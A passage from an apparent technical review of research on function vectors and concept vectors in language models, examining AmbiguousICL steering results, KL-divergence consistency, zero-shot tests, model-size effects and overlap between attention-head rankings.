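| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

The average accuracy hid the problem because the right answer for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 is the same month or a neighbouring one. Vectors that worked for those three shifts and failed on the other nine would score 25%, almost exactly what the worst set achieved. The model had learned the right rule from the examples, since it also applied the rule to months that the examples left out. So the vector had lost something that the model was using. None of the 672 settings of layer and strength restored it.

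Antonym vectors don't necessarily have this fault, since their examples usually involve many different words. But the usual tests would not rule out a related function, such as naming any contrasting word on the same scale, which would also often turn "hot" into "cold". Before concluding that a vector encodes antonymy, researchers would need to check its wrong answers too, for example to see whether it sometimes turns "hot" into "lukewarm".

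## Which vector steers better when the prompt holds examples?

If a function vector encodes "antonym in multiple-choice format", adding it to an open-ended prompt should make the model wrongly answer as if it had options to choose from. A concept vector made from the same prompts should still lead to the opposite word. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in 2026 with AmbiguousICL, a test whose prompts contain examples of two different tasks, so that a vector can push the model towards one of them.

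### A prompt with two tasks

A conference poster by Opiełka and colleagues gives this example prompt: "rich → poor, pretty → ugly, funny → boring, fast → rapide, strong → fort, start → ?". The first three pairs are antonyms and the next two are translations into French, so both "end" and "début" would be reasonable answers. Every prompt has three examples of one relation, which varies between prompts, followed by two examples of English-to-French translation and a query.

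Without steering, the models tend to translate, although most of the examples show the other relation. One possible reason is that the model doesn't give every example the same weight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that a function vector from a prompt with n examples is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per example:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depend on the context, because attention shifts towards examples that are more informative and less ambiguous given the ones before them. If the same holds for AmbiguousICL, the activations at the last token contain information about both tasks, and the two translation examples may carry more weight than the three antonym examples.

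*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) supports the idea that a model can hold two tasks at once. The paper varies the balance between two tasks in Llama 3 8B, either by changing the proportion of examples of each in the prompt or by patching in a weighted average of the two task vectors. Both methods divide the model's probability between the two answers, but patching only partly reproduces the effect of a mixed prompt because it also gives more probability to irrelevant words.

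The steering test tries to change this balance:

1. For each relation, make one function vector and one concept vector from each of three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French and multiple choice.
2. Add one of these six vectors, multiplied by α, to the residual stream at the last token of an AmbiguousICL prompt.
3. Compare the probability of the first relation's answer before and after.

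The vectors come from different prompts than the ones used in the test. The antonym examples in the test are open-ended and in English, so a vector made from open-ended English prompts is in-distribution, while vectors from French or multiple-choice prompts are out-of-distribution. These terms refer only to whether the two sets of prompts match in format, not to the model's training data.

The measure of success is

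ΔP = P_after(y) − P_before(y)

where y is the answer to the first relation, such as "end" for "start". If its probability rises from 5% to 35%, ΔP is 0.30, or 30 percentage points. Opiełka and colleagues averaged ΔP over 100 prompts per relation.

The answer's starting probability limits ΔP. An answer that starts at 60% can gain at most 40 percentage points, so a smaller ΔP for one relation than for another doesn't necessarily mean the vector is weaker. The average ΔP also doesn't show how the gains are spread across prompts. An average of 25 points could come from a moderate gain on every prompt or from a jump from near 0% to near 100% on about a quarter of them.

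### Steering "salty"

One of the queries was "salty". Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% to "sa", the first token of the French translation "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". Opiełka and colleagues then added each of the six antonym vectors and listed the tokens whose probabilities rose most, in percentage points:

| Vector | Made from | Largest gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Open-ended English | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 |
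| Function | Open-ended French | su +31, dou +27, frais +5 |
| Function | Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1, line break +1 |
| Concept | Open-ended English | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
| Concept | Open-ended French | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
| Concept | Multiple choice | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The English function vector had the largest effect on "sweet". The French one also conveyed the relation, but it made the model give opposites in French. "Su" is presumably the start of "sucré" and "dou" the start of "doux", both of which can mean "sweet", and "frais" means "fresh". These answers score as failures because ΔP measures only the effect on "sweet".

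The multiple-choice function vector made the model begin its answer with an opening bracket, as in "(b)", although the prompt offered no options. It didn't visibly convey the relation.

With this bracket, the model started the whole multiple-choice answer from its first character. The example multiple-choice prompt that Opiełka and colleagues print already ends with an opening bracket, and the correct next token is a letter. A vector that only promoted the next token of those prompts would make the letters "a" to "d" more likely. The model's bracket fits the evidence that a function vector triggers a procedure, which later layers then adapt to the prompt at hand.

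The concept vectors mostly raised the probability of the same words, whatever format they came from. Compared with the other two, the multiple-choice vector had a smaller effect on "sweet" and a larger one on "fresh". Words such as "fresh" are also reasonable opposites of "salty", so ΔP for "sweet" understates how far the concept vectors moved the model towards antonyms. The five largest gains add up to 66 points for the English vector, 71 for the French one and 57 for the multiple-choice one.

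The two English vectors raised the same five tokens, and each raised "sweet" by about half. Opiełka and colleagues report that function and concept vectors are orthogonal even when they come from the same format, so these two vectors led to much the same answer despite pointing in unrelated directions.

These numbers come from a single query, so we can't tell how typical they are, and the differences of a few points between vectors could easily reverse on another word. The table also shows the effects at the layer where each kind of vector worked best in-distribution, which could put the French and multiple-choice vectors at a disadvantage if they worked best at another layer.

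### Across relations and models

The broader results from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 mostly follow the same pattern. Function vectors usually give the largest gains when the formats match, and concept vectors help less. When the formats differ, function vectors often lose much of their effect, especially if they come from multiple-choice prompts, while concept vectors more often keep a positive effect.

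For some relations and models, however, function vectors stayed about as effective in a different format. The poster by Opiełka and colleagues simplifies the results into a diagram in which a function vector adds 50 points to "end" in-distribution and leads to "fin" or "(a)" otherwise, while a concept vector always adds 25 points to "end". But for "salty", the English concept vector did almost as well as the English function vector, and the concept vectors' gains varied between 35 and 54 points.

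Opiełka and colleagues emphasise consistency over the size of the gains. To measure it, they compared the model's complete next-token predictions after adding an out-of-distribution vector with those after adding the in-distribution vector of the same kind. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D_KL(p_OOD ‖ p_ID) = Σₓ p_OOD(x) ln [p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)]

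The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

A small example with only three possible outputs shows how it works. All of these probabilities are invented:

| Vector added | "sweet" | French word | Opening bracket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept vector, English | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Concept vector, multiple choice | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
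| Function vector, English | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Function vector, multiple choice | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

For the concept vectors, the divergence is 0.4 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 1.25, or about 0.02. For the function vectors, it is 0.05 ln (1/12) + 0.6 ln 12, or about 1.37. Nearly all of that comes from the bracket, which is likely after the multiple-choice vector and unlikely after the English one. The formula weights each token by its out-of-distribution probability, so it is particularly sensitive to this sort of unwanted output.

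For each relation and kind of vector, Opiełka and colleagues averaged the divergence over prompts and over the five layers with the largest in-distribution ΔP. Concept vectors had a lower average divergence than function vectors across the models. The difference was larger for multiple-choice vectors than for French ones.

A low divergence can also come from a weak vector. If two vectors barely changed the model's prediction, both predictions would stay close to the unsteered one, and the divergence would be almost zero. Concept vectors usually have smaller effects, so they have an advantage on this measure. Choosing layers where the in-distribution vector works well reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dividing the divergence by the size of each vector's effect would make the comparison fairer.

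The "salty" results suggest that weakness isn't the whole explanation, because all three concept vectors changed the prediction greatly and in the same direction.

### French answers from Spanish prompts

Opiełka and colleagues also measured ΔP for the French versions of the answers, such as "sucré" for "sweet", to see how often the language of the answer changed. Function vectors from French prompts raised these probabilities substantially in the two large models and had a negligible effect in the two small ones. Concept vectors barely changed these probabilities.

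Function vectors made from Spanish prompts pushed the models towards French answers almost as strongly as those made from French prompts. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the vectors carry a general signal for translation or for a foreign language, rather than something specific to French. The French in the output probably comes from the test prompt, since two of its five examples have French answers.

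Research on translation gives some independent support for such a signal. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) made function vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish examples in three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added the vectors to prompts without examples and measured how highly the model ranked the correct translations of 120 English words in ten languages. The average rank improved in all ten, including languages such as Hindi and Japanese that were not used to make the vectors.

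These vectors also came from mostly the same heads. Depending on the model, six to eight of the top ten heads for each language pair were in the top ten for every pair. When Laiyk and colleagues removed a vector's direction from the residual stream, translation got worse in the other languages too, while accuracy on general benchmarks changed by at most one or two points.

These results don't show that a vector for French makes a model answer reliably in Hindi. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a token that moves from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large improvement but is still far from being the model's answer. Their vectors also came from translation examples, whereas the Spanish antonym prompts have Spanish words on both sides, and a signal for "translate" may differ from a signal for "answer in a language other than English".

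A test prompt without any French would help to tell these explanations apart. If antonyms competed with plurals instead of translations, a vector made from Spanish prompts might make the model produce Spanish antonyms, or English ones because the prompt contained no foreign words to reinforce its effect.

### Antonyms in Spanish

The concept vectors for "salty" always led to English words, so they may encode "English antonym" rather than "antonym". Opiełka and colleagues checked this by writing the AmbiguousICL prompts in Spanish. One prompt begins with the antonym pairs "final → inicial, inmaduro → madura, norte → sur", then gives two translations from Spanish into English, such as "descendiente → descendant", and ends with the query "vivo" (alive).

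In this version, the right answer is the Spanish antonym "muerto" (dead). Vectors from open-ended Spanish prompts are in-distribution, and those from English or multiple-choice prompts are out-of-distribution. If a concept vector made from English prompts encoded "English antonym", it should make the model output "dead".

The model favoured the Spanish antonym instead. Both kinds of vector had smaller effects than in the original test, but the pattern was similar. Concept vectors again had a lower KL divergence. Opiełka and colleagues infer that a concept vector makes the model more likely to give an antonym, while the examples in the prompt determine the language.

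This is good evidence against "English antonym". It doesn't fully establish that the vector encodes antonymy, because each prompt contains only two tasks. Anything that weakened translation would favor the other task, which is always the one that counts as correct. So a vector could raise the probability of "muerto" without carrying any information about opposites.

The order of the examples creates a similar difficulty, because the three examples of the target relation always come first. A vector that shifted the model's attention towards earlier examples would appear to promote that relation.

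A vector for an unrelated relation would be a useful control, as with the reworded questions in Nadaf's experiment. If a concept vector for plurals also made the model answer "sweet" after "salty", the effect would have little to do with antonyms.

### How the settings affect the comparison

Opiełka and colleagues chose the number of heads, K, and the strength, α, together, by their steering effect on antonym prompts. They tried six values of K, from 1 to 50, and five of α, from 1 to 15. For each model, they kept the combination with the largest average effect over all three formats. The best α was 10 for three of the models and 15 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

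Antonyms are also one of the tested relations, so the antonym results, including those for "salty", are likely somewhat too good. The results for other relations are more trustworthy in this respect because those relations didn't influence the settings.

Averaging over formats also favours settings that work reasonably well across all formats over those that work best when the formats match. Function vectors still gave the largest in-distribution gains. Choosing settings for in-distribution performance alone would probably have increased their lead or left it the same, so this part of the result seems reliable.

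The out-of-distribution comparison is less certain because each model uses one K and one α for both kinds of vector, which may need different settings. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors worked best at a strength of 1 and concept vectors at 10. Those function vectors combined 20 or 100 heads, so a lower strength may have been enough. But multiplying a five-head function vector by 10 is a rather different intervention, and some of the brackets and French words could appear because the vector is too strong. Measuring these effects at several strengths would show whether they appear before the function vector starts to work or only when it is stronger than necessary.

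Using the same α for both kinds of vector also doesn't guarantee that they change the residual stream equally. If one vector is twice as long as another, the longer one still changes the residual stream twice as much when both are multiplied by 10. The difference in ΔP could come partly from length and partly from direction.

### Consistency and right answers

A vector can have a consistent effect without making the model give the right answer. If steering raises the probability of "sweet" from 2% to 30% in every format while "sa" stays at 40%, the effect is consistent, but the model still translates because "sa" remains more likely.

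Opiełka and colleagues therefore also measured top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts for which the right answer is the model's most probable token. They plotted it by layer for four relations in Llama 3.1 70B, alongside the accuracy without steering. They don't give the exact accuracies, and they base their main conclusions on ΔP and the KL divergence.

For "salty", the published changes are enough to work out most of the top-1 results:

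| Vector | Made from | Final probability of "sweet" | Is "sweet" the top token? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Open-ended English | 58% | Yes |
| Function | Open-ended French | about 5% or less | No |
| Function | Multiple choice | about 2% | No |
| Concept | Open-ended English | 51% | Yes |
| Concept | Open-ended French | 56% | Yes |
| Concept | Multiple choice | 37% | Uncertain |

A token with more than half the probability must rank first. At 37%, "sweet" could rank second to "sa", which started at 49% and may have stayed above 37%. So the concept vectors gave the right answer in at least two formats and the function vectors in one. The English function vector's higher ΔP made no difference to the top answer, because the English concept vector had also put "sweet" first.

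ΔP and accuracy can therefore give different impressions. The extra seven points would make no difference to a user who always takes the most probable token, but someone who samples from the model's probabilities would get "sweet" slightly more often. The function vector's advantage would matter to both users on prompts where the smaller gain isn't enough to overtake the translation.

### Why the 2025 results were different

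Concept vectors were much less robust in the first version of the experiment, in which Opiełka and colleagues tested only antonyms in 2025. Function vectors again did better than concept vectors when both came from open-ended English prompts, while concept vectors did better when both came from French prompts. But when the vectors came from multiple-choice prompts, performance fell almost to the unsteered level for both kinds.

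At the time, the researchers linked this to how similar the concept vectors were. The French vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 to the English ones and worked equally well, while the multiple-choice vectors, at 0.7, failed. A vector might therefore need a similarity somewhere above 0.7 to work in place of another.

That would be a lot to conclude from two values, and the 2026 results make it less plausible, since multiple-choice concept vectors then often worked. Nor was a similarity above 0.8 enough in Nadaf's tests. The difference between the two versions is more likely to come from one or more of the changes in method:

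| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples in the test prompt | 10, with the two tasks in random order | 3 of the first relation, then 2 translations |
| Heads in a function vector | 20 or 100 | 1 to 5 |
| How the function heads were chosen | Causal effect on ten of Todd and colleagues' datasets | Causal effect across seven relations in three formats |
| Heads in a concept vector | 3 | 1 to 5 |
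| How the concept heads were chosen | RSA on three verbal relations | RSA on seven relations |
| Strength (α) | 1 for function vectors, 10 for concept vectors | 10 or 15 for both |
| Layer | One fixed layer for each kind of vector | Results for every layer |

A plausible cause is how the settings were chosen. In 2026, a combination of K and α scored well only if it also worked for vectors from French and multiple-choice prompts. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues chose the layer for concept vectors by testing English ones, so multiple-choice vectors did not affect the choice. The layer can't be the only cause, though, because the multiple-choice concept vector still worked in the 2026 results for "salty", which also come from a layer chosen for its in-distribution effect.

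The selected heads themselves may be better. A head that responds alike to seven relations in three formats has met a stricter criterion than one selected on three relations, so its output may carry over better to a new format.

The prompts could matter too. Ten examples give the model more information about both tasks than five do, which might make its preference harder to change. Mixing the tasks at random also prevents a vector from working just by steering the model towards the earlier examples. If the concept vectors in 2026 owed some of their effect to the order of the examples, they would have worked less well on the 2025 prompts. But English and French concept vectors also worked in 2025, so the order can't account for everything.

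So many things changed between the two papers that we can't tell which change made the multiple-choice concept vectors work. An easy first step would be to run the 2026 vectors on the 2025 prompts. If the multiple-choice vectors still worked, the improvement would have to come from the heads or the settings. If they failed again, the likely explanation for the improvement would be that the 2026 prompts were shorter and more orderly.

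## What happens without examples, and does model size matter?

An AmbiguousICL prompt already contains three examples of the relation that the vector should promote. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues also tried a harder case, a zero-shot prompt with only a query such as "fast:", where the vector has to supply the relation by itself. Concept vectors did far worse there than function vectors:

| Model | Function vector | Concept vector | Gap |
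| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% | 36 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 2% | 56 points |

The results for function vectors are roughly in line with those of Todd and colleagues, whose three models reached 57% to 84% accuracy. The effect of the concept vectors is harder to judge because the comparison doesn't include the models' accuracy without a vector. Todd and colleagues' models got 5% to 8% right without one, so 2% may be no improvement.

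### Does the gap grow with the model?

The gap is 20 points wider in the larger model. Eight of those points come from better function vectors and twelve from worse concept vectors. It is tempting to conclude that the two kinds of vector move apart as models grow, but the researchers scaled up only one of them:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads in the model | 1,024 | 5,120 |
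| Heads in the function vector | 20 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| Heads in the concept vector | 3 (0.29%) | 3 (0.06%) |
| Strength of the function vector | 1 | 1 |
| Strength of the concept vector | 10 | 10 |

The higher strength partly makes up for the small number of concept heads, but less so in the larger model. Suppose every head's output has length 1. If all the outputs point the same way, their lengths add up, so the added function vector has length 20 in the 8B model and 100 in the 70B model, while the added concept vector has length 30 in both. If the outputs are at right angles to each other, the length grows with the square root of the number of heads. The function vector then has length 4.5 in the 8B model and 10 in the 70B model, and the concept vector has length 17 in both.

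Real outputs differ in length and overlap somewhat, so these numbers are only illustrations. In both cases, though, the concept vector shrinks relative to the function vector, by a factor of 5 in the first and about 2.2 in the second. This could explain some or all of the wider gap.

The choice of layer may also have put concept vectors at a disadvantage. Opiełka and colleagues picked layers 14 and 31 because concept vectors worked best there on AmbiguousICL prompts, but they might work better at another layer on zero-shot prompts. And two models from the same family are little evidence of a trend with model size.

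### The 2026 repetition

In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test at every layer of four models. This time both kinds of vector had the same number of heads and the same strength within each model.

| Model | Heads in each vector | Share of the model's heads | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.10% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 0.10% | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | 0.38% | 10 |
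| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 | 0.10% | 15 |

Concept vectors again had little effect. The paper plots a curve for each relation and model and calls the effect minimal, but gives no numbers. So the weakness of concept vectors in zero-shot prompts can't be due only to using fewer heads than function vectors or to being added at the wrong layer.

The repetition doesn't show that the gap grows with size. If concept vectors have almost no effect in any of the four models, a wider gap in the larger models would have to come from stronger function vectors.

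The two kinds of vector may still differ in length, and the researchers apparently tuned the settings on AmbiguousICL prompts. A concept vector may need more heads or more strength when the prompt contains no examples.

The way researchers chose the heads also favours function vectors in this test. They included a head in a function vector if its output raised the probability of the right answer in a prompt whose examples no longer showed the task. A zero-shot prompt doesn't show the task either, so the test measures nearly the same ability they selected for. They chose the concept heads without looking at the answer. We would therefore expect function vectors to do better, but the result is still informative because a concept head could still have had a large effect.

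In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) made function vectors from instructions. Accuracy rose when they chose heads with a gradient-based method, and also when they distributed the steering instead of adding the heads' outputs into one vector. Nobody seems to have tried distributed steering with concept heads, so their weakness might be partly due to the usual procedure of summing the heads' outputs and adding the result at one layer.

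### Starting a task or strengthening one

Opiełka and colleagues interpret these results to mean that a function vector can start a task that is absent from the prompt, while a concept vector can only strengthen one that is already there. In an AmbiguousICL prompt, the antonym examples give the model some information about antonyms. The concept vector amplifies this information until it outweighs the translation examples. The query "fast:" on its own includes no examples, so there is no such information to amplify.

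In 2025 they had suggested instead that concept vectors lack the lower-level details a model needs for a correct output. A model might then have the idea of an opposite but no indication of what kind of answer to give. In this explanation, a zero-shot prompt is missing the form of the answer rather than the relation, as in the other explanation.

The corrupted prompts from the search for function-vector heads help to distinguish between the explanations. A prompt such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?" shows that the answer should be a single English word, but its pairs have no consistent relation. If concept vectors lacked only the form of the answer, the concept heads should have had large effects here. But in Llama 3.1 70B, none of the top five concept heads was among the five heads with the largest effects. This favours the 2026 explanation, although it isn't quite a test of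 concept vectors, because the researchers patched one head at a time and didn't multiply its output by 10.

A simpler possibility is that concept vectors have the same effect in both kinds of prompt, but the right answer starts from a much lower probability in a zero-shot prompt. The "salty" example allows a rough check. The English concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" from 2% to 51%, which multiplies its odds by about 50. The English function vector raised it to 58%, multiplying the odds by almost 70. If each vector multiplied the odds by the same amount in every prompt, an answer that started at 0.1% would rise to about 5% with the concept vector and 6% with the function vector.

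This would explain why concept vectors have so little effect without examples, but it would also make function vectors fail, and they don't. So the function vector seems to provide something in a zero-shot prompt that it doesn't need to provide in an AmbiguousICL prompt. But one query is weak evidence, and on average the two kinds of vector differ more in AmbiguousICL than they did for "salty".

### One example or an instruction

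If concept vectors strengthen a task that is already present, their effect should depend on how clearly the prompt expresses it. This leads to predictions for cases between a bare query and a full set of examples:

- With one example, as in "big → small, clean →", the prompt suggests opposites but leaves other possibilities open. An antonym concept vector should help more here than with the bare query. Further examples should increase its effect at first, until the model gets the answer right anyway and has little left to gain.
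- An instruction such as "Give the opposite of this word" names the relation directly. A concept vector should help the model follow it, especially if the prompt also contains examples of another task.
- With five translation examples and no antonyms, an antonym concept vector should do almost nothing. If it still made the model answer "sweet" after "salty", it would have started the task by itself, and the explanation would be wrong.

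Neither paper reports any of these tests. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues varied the number of examples in the prompts they extracted concept vectors from, and measured whether the vectors became more alike. They did not measure whether a vector could steer a prompt with only one example.

Davidson and colleagues came closest to running the test with instructions, but they used function vectors, which they made from instructions and added to prompts that had no instructions. For now, the distinction between starting and strengthening is a plausible account of two extremes, but there are no data on the cases between them.

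### Do larger models carry more of the format?

In AmbiguousICL, function vectors from French prompts pushed the two large models towards French answers but had a negligible such effect on the two small ones. This is better evidence for an effect of size than the 2025 zero-shot comparison, because the pattern appears in both Llama and Qwen.

Here, too, the function vectors differ in their number of heads, with one in the small Llama model and five in the large one, and three in the small Qwen model and five in the large one. If some heads carry mainly the relation and others mainly the language, a vector with a single head could leave out the language, whatever the size of the model. Making five-head vectors for the small models would be a simple way to test this. The smaller models may also know fewer of the French answers, which would leave fewer for a vector to promote.

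### Function-vector heads in small and large models

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the heads behind function vectors with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. After "hot → cold … hot →", for example, an induction head would promote "cold".

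They removed the task information from a group of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over many tasks, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. A head can score high on both measures, so in their main comparison they removed only function-vector heads that were not among the top 2% of induction heads, and only induction heads that were not among the top 2% of function-vector heads.

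In the smallest model, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects. The difference grew with model size. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

Larger models seem to rely more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. But a larger model usually starts with higher accuracy, so its accuracy can fall further, and the gap between the two kinds of heads widens partly because induction heads become less important. The experiment didn't include concept heads, so it can't show whether the gap between function and concept vectors grows with model size.

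The causal effects of single heads followed no clear trend with model size. They were highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, and very low in both the smallest model and Llama 2 7B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest, on evidence they consider preliminary, that the width of the heads may matter. Each head is 256 numbers wide in Pythia 1B and 128 in Pythia 1.4B, compared with 64 to 80 in other models of about that size. Adding a function vector to shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy in most of the models, but not in Pythia 2.8B, where the heads are only 80 numbers wide. An apparent effect of model size could therefore come from how the designers divided the layers into heads.

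### Thirty-six models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of function vectors. They tried up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks such as antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. For each model and task, they compared the model's accuracy with a vector and no examples to its accuracy with five examples.

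| Vector | More than half of five-example accuracy | More than 75% | More than 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% |

The entries are shares of all the combinations. With default settings, a function vector recovered more than half of the five-example accuracy in just under half of the combinations. The full search also tried up to 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64. It covered eight values of each across 32 layers, or 2,048 settings per task. Da Silva and colleagues report the best setting on only 50 test words, so some of the improvement is probably luck. Even with the full search, function vectors never recovered more than half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations.

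A wider search raised the share in the first column by 29 points for function vectors, but nobody has reported a similar search for concept vectors in zero-shot prompts. Concept vectors might therefore do better than 2% or 14% with other settings, although the 2026 results give little reason to expect a large improvement.

Size mattered more for task vectors than for function vectors. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors showed hardly any pattern across models, and in the Gemma 2 family they worked especially badly in the largest, 27-billion-parameter model.

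### Family and instruction tuning

Two models of similar size can respond quite differently to function vectors. On the capitals task, GPT-J comes close to its best result with a function vector from only two of its 448 heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector did not work until Da Silva and colleagues included 128 of 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. GPT-J's heads are twice as wide, which fits Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion, but a factor of two can't account for the difference between 2 heads and 128. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear link to the architectural features they checked, including the number of layers and heads.

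Nadaf's logit-lens results for Mistral also differed from those for Llama and Gemma, although the models were similar in size. Any difference between a small model from one family and a large model from another could therefore be due to family rather than size.

Further training after the initial stage, such as training to follow instructions, also matters. In the 36-model study, function vectors worked better on average in models with this further training, particularly when the base version did badly, while task vectors mostly worked worse or no better. Comparing a small base model with a large instruction-tuned one would therefore mix the effects of size and further training, and whether the further training helped or hurt would depend on the kind of vector.

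Newer models are not necessarily easier to steer, and the kind of task can matter more than the model. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) compared GPT-J, from 2021, with the much more recent Qwen3 4B, using only test items that each model got right with ten examples. When the task was to find the negating word in a sentence, such as "not", function and task vectors recovered about 90% of these answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. When the task was to find the part of the sentence that the negation applies to, they recovered between 0% and 50%.

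The zero-shot evidence for concept vectors comes only from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, both from 2024, with at most 72 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to compare several models from one family with the same training, and tune the number of heads and the strength separately for each kind of vector on zero-shot prompts. The Pythia models come in many sizes and share their training data, but the smaller ones may be too weak at multiple choice to have recognisable concept heads.

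## Does the model rely on the heads that encode concepts?

Steering experiments show how a model responds when a researcher adds a vector. Opiełka and colleagues also draw a conclusion about what a model does when nobody interferes with it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Some attention heads encode a relation, such as "antonym", in much the same way in every input format.
2. Activation patching finds the heads that drive the right answer, and they are different heads.
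3. The model's most abstract representations of relations are therefore not the main cause of its success at in-context learning.

They cautiously conclude that models may not need these representations to solve analogies, or may not mainly use them. That would still be surprising, because cognitive scientists have long argued that people generalise by representing relations abstractly.

Concept scores and patching provide different kinds of evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that observing activations reveals only associations, while interventions such as patching support claims about how a particular edit changes the output on average over a set of prompts. A concept score comes from observation alone, so it shows only an association. A small patching effect shows only that one edit did little, and the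 model may still rely on the head.

### How many heads do the two rankings share?

Opiełka and colleagues ranked every head twice, once by concept score and once by average indirect effect (AIE), and counted how many heads appeared near the top of both lists. If the two rankings were unrelated, each of the top K concept heads would have a probability of K/N of also being a top K function head, where N is the number of heads in the model. The expected overlap is therefore

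K × K/N = K²/N.

For the top 100 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, this is 10,000/1,024, or about 9.8.

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared in top 20 | Expected by chance | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2.0 |

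In every model, the top five heads for function vectors and the top five for concept vectors did not overlap. The steering vectors used at most five heads, so the function and concept vectors came from separate heads.

But the models have so many heads that two unrelated rankings would also produce an overlap of about 0 or 1. The top of the table therefore shows that a very high concept score poorly predicts a very large causal effect, but it doesn't show that encoding a concept and driving the answer exclude each other. Two good measures of the same property would agree far more often. When Pinier and colleagues measured causal effects in Llama 3.1 70B by full patching and by a faster approximation, the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads.

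Among the top 100 heads on each list, the overlap is well above chance, at about three times the expected number in three of the models and almost seven times in Qwen 2.5 72B. In Qwen 2.5 7B, nearly four in ten of the top concept heads are also top function heads, so "largely distinct" describes the small models less well than the large ones. The comparison is a bit unfair to the small models, though, since 100 heads are 13% of the heads in Qwen 2.5 7B and only 2% of those in the 70B and 72B models.

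The extra overlap could arise simply because both kinds of head are concentrated in similar layers. If the top 100 of each kind all lay in the same third of Llama 3.1 8B, the expected overlap would triple to 29, slightly more than the actual 28. The significance test treats every head in the model as equally likely to make either list, so it can't distinguish a shared role from a shared location. Shuffling the rankings within each layer would distinguish them. In Qwen 2.5 72B, tripling the expected overlap would give only about 6, but the actual overlap is 13.

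The order of the heads around rank 100 in the function ranking may also be partly noise, because most heads have an AIE very close to zero and only a few have a clear effect. This noise would make the overlap look smaller than it is.

### Patching from one format into another

The usual patching test might be biased against concept heads. Both prompts have the same format, so a head specialised in that format can score well. A head that encodes the relation in every format should be most likely to score well when the two prompts differ in format.

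Opiełka and colleagues therefore repeated the search in Llama 3.1 70B for all six combinations of source and target format. For each combination, they compared the five heads that had the largest effects to the original top five function heads and top five concept heads.

| Output taken from | Patched into | Largest AIE | Function heads in top 5 | Concept heads in top 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
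| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, patching in one head's output raised the probability of the right answer by 41 percentage points on average. One function head in layer 31 ranked in the top five every time, and no concept head ever did. This is good evidence that the original result doesn't come from patching within a single format.

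The last two rows contribute little to it. Their effects are only one or two points, so the top five heads are hardly distinguishable from the rest, and even the function heads mostly drop out of the top five. Patching may have little effect on multiple choice because the model compares the options at earlier tokens, while the patch changes only the last token. Or the right option may already be fairly probable in a corrupted prompt, since it is often the only word related to the query.

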